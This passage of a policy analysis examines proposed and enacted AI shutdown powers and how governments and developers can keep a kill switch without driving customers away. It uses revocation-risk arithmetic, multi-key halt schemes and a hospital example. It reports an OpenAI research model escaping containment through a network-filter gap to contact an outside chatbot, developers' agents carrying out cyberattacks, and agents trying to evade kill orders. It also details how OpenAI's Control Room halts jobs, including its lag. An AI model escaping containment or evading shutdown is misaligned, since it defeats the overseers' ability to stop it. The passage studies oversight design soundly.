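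A state that issues formal orders only after a company refuses a request would probably issue few, because most companies would comply when asked. This would spare customers some heavy-handed shutdowns, but it would also leave them with no order to challenge, like the companies left out of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview.

In the week of the recommendations, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks its agents had carried out. A lawsuit can make a developer more careful without interrupting service to its customers, but it comes too late to stop the attack that prompted it.

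Feldgoise and colleagues list two more proposals in Congress for AI kill switches, Senate bill S.5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, concerns general oversight of advanced AI but could limit what California does. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That might override California's 48-hour deadline, but it might still allow a state shutdown power, which isn't on that list. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under a revised summary from Trahan, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

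Other jurisdictions already have rules on stopping AI. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The button is for the people who oversee a system in daily use, so customers have little reason to fear it. A South Korean law provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

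| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| S.5417 and the Kean bill | Proposals |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposal, with revised text still to come |
| California's shutdown power | Recommendation; legislators can introduce bills from December 7 |
| EU and South Korean provisions | Enacted |

The federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. If he doesn't get one, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control. He will have more influence there because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

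### What the rules would change for customers

Some supporters expect a kill switch to attract customers. In the sponsors' press release, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". He is probably right about a switch that the customer or the developer controls. A bank would rather use an agent it can stop, and Salesforce already sells such a control. Axios quotes the company as saying that its kill order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". A switch that DHS controls is less attractive, because DHS could interrupt the bank's work over an unrelated incident. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters favored requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, but voters don't bear the consequences of losing a supplier.

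Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill names the official and lists the possible actions, so their objection is strongest on when an order would be justified. A customer can estimate how often an AI model will cause $100 million in damage, but will find it much harder to guess how often officials will decide that a model has pursued an unintended goal. The broad definition of loss of control could therefore keep revocation risk, p in the earlier formula, higher than the bill's sponsors intend.

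Graduated steps would help customers more, because they reduce L, the loss from a cut-off. In the earlier example, the user left once the risk passed 5%. If an order moved customers to an earlier version of the model and cut their loss from 200 to 50, they would stay until the risk reached 20%. Under the bill, CISA would only consider requiring a move to an earlier version, although no other part of the bill could do as much to keep customers.

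Users would get the notice with the order or after it, too late to prepare. A company would still learn why its software had stopped, so its engineers could switch to a backup instead of looking for a fault. Advance warning would be more useful to honest customers, but it would also alert an attacker.

Review by the appeals court protects customers only if the developer asks for it. The bill gives the right to seek review to the company under the order and doesn't mention its customers. A developer may prefer to stay on good terms with the government, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, has different interests. The bill doesn't stop customers from suing under other laws, but they would be unlikely to get a quick ruling.

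An order would also last until DHS withdrew it or a court struck it down, and the bill doesn't say what a company must do before it can restore access to its model. Perez found that none of the forty sets of rules fully explains when a stopped system may resume. Yet the government and Anthropic arranged a staged return in June without such rules. A law could require officials to set the conditions for a return when they issue an order, and to renew the order after a fixed period if they still think it necessary.

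Even a well-drafted act might not lower revocation risk much, because the bill would leave Commerce's export powers as they are. After the June order, Rozenshtein argued that Washington had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu's bill would create a framework for DHS, but Commerce could still send another letter with none of the bill's limits. An official who had no covered incident to cite would have a reason to prefer the letter. The new procedure would reduce revocation risk for foreign customers only if the government used it in place of export law.

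## Ways to keep a shutdown option that users will accept

A law like the AI Kill Switch Act might not change revocation risk much, so a government that wants to keep the switch without losing customers needs other measures. In the earlier formula for a user's choice, a measure can help by lowering p (the chance of a cut-off), lowering L (the loss when one happens), or raising V (the value of the overseen model). Most of the proposals also reduce safety somewhat, because a switch that interrupts fewer people is usually slower or easier to get around.

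### Narrower halts

The narrowest way to cut off access is to close a single account. Other customers don't notice, and they have little reason to expect the same treatment. But an attacker can open another account, so the operator has to know who its customers are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates twenty ways of monitoring, checking and restricting AI models in use, points out that identity checks are harder at this stage than in training. A company that rents computers to train a model is a large customer making a long commitment, whereas a running model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from automated programs.

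With better identity checks, Anthropic could have kept serving American citizens in June instead of switching everyone off. But the same checks would also make it easier to cut off foreigners for political reasons, which could raise their risk of losing access. The June order interrupted American businesses as well as foreign ones, which probably gave officials a reason to end it quickly. An order that affected only foreigners would have fewer opponents in Washington.

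An operator can also block one kind of request and leave the rest of the service running, as Anthropic did with the new filter on Fable 5. This lowers revocation risk only if officials trust the filter enough to keep the model on sale when someone finds a way around the safeguards.

Anthropic has tried to earn that trust by matching its response to the severity of each bypass. If attackers were using a bypass to damage power grids or banks, the company says it would start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. A small flaw would get a small fix, but a bypass that opened a whole class of attacks would defeat the filter, and withdrawing the model might be the only quick remedy.

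Ansari finds that companies already sell or use the technology behind 15 of his 20 mechanisms for narrow halts. But he considers them ready only where the host cooperates and the user has limited skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself, which is a serious problem for plans to host American models abroad.

### OpenAI's halt system for research

A developer can stop its own training and testing runs without cutting off any customers. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the company's network filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued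 for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

That autumn OpenAI introduced a central halt system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. It tracks the company's research jobs, including training, testing and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works:

1. If the AI monitor that watches a job detects a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
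2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended.
3. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The whole process takes at most 35 seconds from the order to stop. The delay happens because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions instead of looking them up every time, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

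With the same alert and human response as in September, a working halt would have ended the run in under 19 minutes instead of almost three hours. Nearly all of those minutes were spent noticing the problem, and a faster switch can't shorten that step.

This kind of halt leaves p and L unchanged for customers, because OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services. Customers may have to wait longer for new models, but that does far less damage than losing a model a business already depends on. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI held back models including GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

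Refusing all requests when the shutdown switch fails is sensible in research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. In a service with customers, the same rule would turn every fault in the switch into an outage. If the switch works 99.9% of the time, a hospital would lose its AI model for about nine hours a year even if there were no emergency. A switch for these services probably has to leave the model running when the switch breaks, which gives attackers a reason to disable it first.

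OpenAI decides when to use Control Room and could choose not to. A legislature could let officials order such a halt, which would give customers no reason to leave. This power would cover dangers from a developer's own agents, like the Hugging Face break-in, but only after somebody had traced the agents to their owner.

### Softer landings

In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. A developer can plan for this by keeping an older model running and letting customers test their software on it in advance. This greatly lowers L, because most work continues at slightly lower quality. How much it reduces safety depends on the danger. If only the newest model can carry out a certain attack, officials can safely leave the older one on, but in June the older models had the worrying ability too.

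Customers can also ask for contracts with notice and transition periods, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend where a supplier will agree to them. Notice does not reduce safety when a developer retires a model or changes its terms, but in an emergency it would warn the attacker. A law could therefore require notice for every revocation except an emergency shutdown. Officials who wanted to skip the notice would have to declare an emergency, and a court could later examine whether there had been one.

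Customers also lose less from a cut-off if they can switch suppliers quickly. Schoemaker argues in *The Off-Switch Problem* that a cut-off becomes an inconvenience if people can move their data and software between AI suppliers without rebuilding them. He doesn't expect suppliers to arrange this voluntarily, since they profit when leaving is expensive. Governments would have to require open standards and exit rights through competition law and their own contracts.

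Easier switching also makes it easier to leave for good. In the earlier example, the user left once the risk passed 5%. Suppose open standards cut the loss from 200 to 60 but raise the value of the alternative from 90 to 94, because moving is easier. With the hosted model still worth 100, the break-even risk is then 6/60, or 10%, so the user tolerates twice as much risk even though leaving is easier. If the standards cut the loss only to 120, the break-even risk stays at 5% and they do not improve retention. Open standards also ease a move to a private copy as much as a move to another overseen system.

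### What countries can arrange for themselves

Woodward and Rogoyski don't think any country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently. They propose several layers of protection. A government would negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on domestic computers, keep open-weight models as a backup, share computing centers with its neighbors, train skilled people and persuade them to stay, and fix the basic security weaknesses that most attackers still exploit.

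Some of these layers are fairly cheap. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million dollars, by their estimate, and a national capacity to test models costs tens of millions a year. They think spending on basic security would almost certainly protect a poorer country more today than training a model would.

For individual organizations, they recommend two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight backup that staff test regularly. A withdrawal like the one in June would then limit the organization's work but not stop it. These measures lower L but don't change p.

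The advice to choose suppliers from two producing countries is hard to follow. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China, so a buyer would need a supplier from each. A health ministry that won't send patient records to a Chinese company is left with American suppliers, and the US government can cut off all of them. The ministry then has to rely mainly on its open-weight backup for protection against a cutoff. Running that backup can take a lot of hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3.

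Small countries can share the expense. Schoemaker describes a United Nations program, timbuktoo, that is setting up computing centers for startups and universities across Africa. He warns that a local server gives a country little control if foreigners finance it and decide what runs on it. A national supplier doesn't solve the problem either if it is just as hard to leave as an American one.

The United States follows similar advice at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum directing national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their important systems. A month later, Secretary Rubio told diplomats in a cable to discourage other countries from trying to build rivals to American AI.

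### Access guarantees between governments

An access guarantee would lower p directly. Woodward and Rogoyski want one modeled on international agreements on energy and defense supplies. The producing country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before imposing a restriction, exempt them where possible, and offer a remedy to those it cut off.

A developer can't give this guarantee alone, because its government can overrule it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), the administration was also choosing which NATO allies could use the models best suited to cyberattacks and cyber defense.

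Informal arrangements have proved fragile even for close allies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By October 11 the White House was reversing the decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. American companies face similar uncertainty over the "trusted partner" program, which gives selected companies advanced models before the public, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

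Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europe access to American AI. A formal guarantee is possible, since Washington does give assurances when it needs something. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections to the EU joining the Pax Silica supply chain alliance after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. Europe also has bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski mention ASML's chipmaking machines, and Reiners notes that the EU and Canada plan to negotiate together.

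The producing country is the most likely to break the agreement. It can declare an emergency, or a new president can drop the policy. A guarantee is more credible if breaking it would hurt the country that gave it, so Woodward and Rogoyski want enforceable terms and a right to buy a substitute. Allies could also break the agreement by accepting access but failing to police its use. An exemption for German companies would cover a front company set up in Frankfurt by a hostile intelligence service. The main safety risks of guaranteeing access are this loophole and any delay while officials consult allies before acting.

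Britain can raise the matter when it takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

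The plan leaves out continued access. A government could respect all four aims and still cut every other member off from its models. The British have good reason to want continued access included, because Washington refused them an exemption in June and then kept new models from their testers. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest international norms that would fit the compact well. Countries would protect continuity of access, make exceptions for defenders in an emergency, and avoid using access as a weapon. The United States and China, the only two producers of frontier models, both belong to the G20, so both would take part in the discussions. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and either country could ignore one with few consequences.

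### Local hosting with more than one key

The United States made its promise not to degrade the GPS signal more credible by ordering satellites that couldn't degrade it. The nearest equivalent for AI is to put a copy of the model on servers in the customer's country, so that a letter from the US government doesn't immediately cut off access.

Moving the servers isn't enough. In June, companies that used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost it when everyone else did, because Anthropic had to comply regardless of who owned the machines. The local operator would need a legal right to keep running the model, and the governments involved would need an agreement on when to stop it. American law would also have to allow the arrangement, and the Commerce Department could block it from the start, because sending a model's weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a foreigner's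 question.

The agreement could require more than one approval for a halt. Suppose the American government, the host government and an international body each hold a key. Each has a 5% chance in any year of wanting to stop the model for a bad reason, and a 90% chance of approving a necessary halt within an hour. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Who can order a halt | Chance of a wrongful halt in a year | Chance of a necessary halt within an hour |
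|---|---|---|
| One holder, with no others | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of the three | 14% | 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three together | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three to agree beats a single holder on both counts. It protects customers from one government's bad decision, and it still works when one holder is unavailable or unpersuaded. However, real governments don't decide independently. Allies share intelligence, so one mistaken report could convince two of them, and a powerful ally can pressure a weaker one. The true chance of a wrongful halt would therefore be higher than 0.7%.

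Each party could also break the agreement without using its key:

- The American government could forbid the developer to send updates and repairs. The model would keep running but fall behind.
- The host government could cut the power, refuse to carry out a halt, or copy the weights. The developer could keep the weights encrypted except inside the chips that use them, but a government with physical control of the building has plenty of time to attack that protection.
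- The local operator could misreport who uses the model or which model is running. Ansari considers this kind of dishonest host and finds no adequate defense when a capable state is behind it.
- The developer could leave itself a hidden way to switch the model off.

The largest safety risk of local hosting is theft. Every additional site is another target, and a thief who copied the weights would have a frontier model that none of the key holders could shut down. Local hosting therefore suits models whose theft would be tolerable, perhaps those a generation behind the best. It suits allies with well-protected data centers better than the countries with the most reason to fear a cut-off. Controls built into the chips could make copies harder to run elsewhere, but buyers would then have to worry that those controls could be used to cut them off.

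### Open-weight models under supervision

Another approach is to let people use open-weight models, which many want, while keeping some oversight of them. Hosting companies are the natural place for that oversight because they serve most users of the largest models. The Little Tech Association, an American trade group, made this point in a July letter to officials, which Woodward and Rogoyski discuss. The group also cited a survey of founders backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosts or on their own hardware.

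OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosts as well as developers to secure the systems they control. Ansari notes that a host's filters can stay in place even if someone has retrained the model to remove its own safeguards.

Monitored hosting gives honest users a low L because they can change hosts, and it still keeps some oversight. But that freedom weakens the safeguard, since a host that checks its customers carefully may lose business to one that doesn't. Monitored hosting also doesn't cover private copies. It works best if most countries with large data centers impose similar duties, but any country that wants to attract hosting companies could refuse to.

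A developer can also release an open-weight model in stages. It might give the model to selected testers, then offer it to everyone as a monitored service, and publish the weights only after some months without serious misuse. Until then the developer can still withdraw the model. Users face revocation risk during the service stage, but they know it will end. The safety benefit depends on whether the developer is willing to withhold the weights if the evidence is bad. Competition makes that difficult, because a rival that publishes first can take the users who were waiting.

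American or European open-weight models could replace Chinese ones, as several American companies have urged. Users would no longer depend on Beijing for the next version, and domestic regulators could require tests before release. But nobody could recall these models either. They might even increase displacement, because a trustworthy open-weight model raises A, the value of the alternative. A German bank that would never use a Chinese model might leave its hosted American one for a European model it could keep.

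So far the European supply is limited. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a consortium of British firms that was due to release an open-weight national model in late 2026. The model was to be trained on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The British model could serve the country's public bodies well and still not replace Kimi K3 for demanding work.

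### When a promise delays a necessary shutdown

A promise that is binding enough to reassure users might also keep officials from acting quickly enough in a real emergency. Agents that break out of a test can attack another company within hours. If officials must first publish reasons, consult allies and collect a second key, the damage may be done before they finish. But if they can skip these steps whenever they declare an emergency, the promise would do little to reassure users.

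A time limit deals with much of this problem. An authorized official could stop a model at once without anyone's consent, but the halt would lapse after three days unless a second authority, such as a court or another key holder, approved an extension. The promise would then limit how long a halt lasts without restricting officials in the first hours. Under this rule, the order against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, would have needed a second approval on June 15.

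Users lose far less from a short halt than from an open-ended one. Take the user from the earlier example, with V at 100 and A at 90. Suppose the user loses 200 in an open-ended halt and 15 in a three-day halt, and the yearly chance of a halt is 6%. If every halt is open-ended, staying is worth 88, which is less than A, so the user leaves. If halts lapse after three days and officials extend one in ten indefinitely, staying is worth about 98. If officials ordered halts three times as often, at 18% a year, staying would still be worth about 94. Under these assumptions, a government that limits the length of its halts can use the switch more often without driving this user away.

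Officials could abuse the rule by ordering one short halt after another, so it would have to forbid a second halt over the same facts. They could also use the threat of three days without service as leverage, though it would be weak. Requiring compensation would discourage careless orders, but an official who feared a large bill might hesitate when speed mattered. A public fund that paid customers whether or not the halt proved justified would reduce their losses without giving the official a reason to hesitate.

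The objection still applies where a government has given up physical control. If a model on foreign servers starts causing serious harm and the host refuses to act, the government's legal power to halt it for three days won't stop it. For a model that might be dangerous to leave running, it would be safer to let any one key holder order the first halt and require two to extend it. Users would face more interruptions, but they would be short.

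### A hospital group chooses a supplier

In this invented example, staff at a British hospital group use AI to draft discharge letters, sort referrals and summarize records. The group can use a hosted American model, worth £10 million a year after costs, or run an open-weight model on its own machines, worth £8.8 million. Losing its model without a replacement would cost the group £20 million in canceled appointments, overtime and rebuilt software.

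The group's managers put the chance that the newest model is withdrawn over a safety problem at 6% a year, and the chance that Washington cuts Britain off from all American models at 2%. The combined 8% chance of losing access gives an expected loss of £1.6 million. Staying is worth £8.4 million, which is less than leaving is worth, so the group would leave.

The supplier could promise to keep an older model running, which the group would test every few months at a cost of £100,000 a year. This would cut the loss from £20 million to £4 million if only the newest model is withdrawn, but it wouldn't help if all American models are cut off. Alternatively, Britain could obtain an access guarantee that exempts health services from political restrictions. If the managers believe the guarantee, the chance they assign to a complete cut-off falls from 2% to 0.5%, but it wouldn't prevent a model from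 being withdrawn for safety reasons. The last column shows what happens if the open-weight model improves until it is worth £9.4 million.

| Measures | Expected loss per year (£ million) | Value of staying (£ million) | Choice if leaving is worth 8.8 | Choice if leaving is worth 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.60 | 8.40 | Leave | Leave |
| Access guarantee | 1.30 | 8.70 | Leave | Leave |
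| Older model as fallback | 0.64 | 9.26 | Stay | Leave |
| Both | 0.34 | 9.56 | Stay | Stay |

The guarantee alone doesn't persuade the group to stay, because most of the risk it sees comes from safety withdrawals. The fallback alone is enough, and it doesn't require any government to sign an agreement. Once the open-weight model improves, it takes both measures to persuade the group to stay. If the managers only half believe the guarantee and put the chance of a complete cut-off at 1.25%, staying with both measures is worth £9.41 million, barely more than leaving.

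The group could instead follow Woodward and Rogoyski and keep its own open-weight backup. If that cost £500,000 a year and reduced the loss from either kind of cut-off to £5 million, staying would be worth £9.1 million. This is slightly less than with the older hosted model, but the backup would protect the group even if Washington broke its word. A British bill on cyber security would toughen the rules for essential services, including health. Woodward and Rogoyski would like the organizations that provide these services to plan for losing access to AI as well as for attacks.

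Keeping a hospital on an overseen AI system adds little safety in itself. The larger benefit is that officials can stop the newest model on early evidence of a problem if the hospital can keep using the older one to produce discharge letters.
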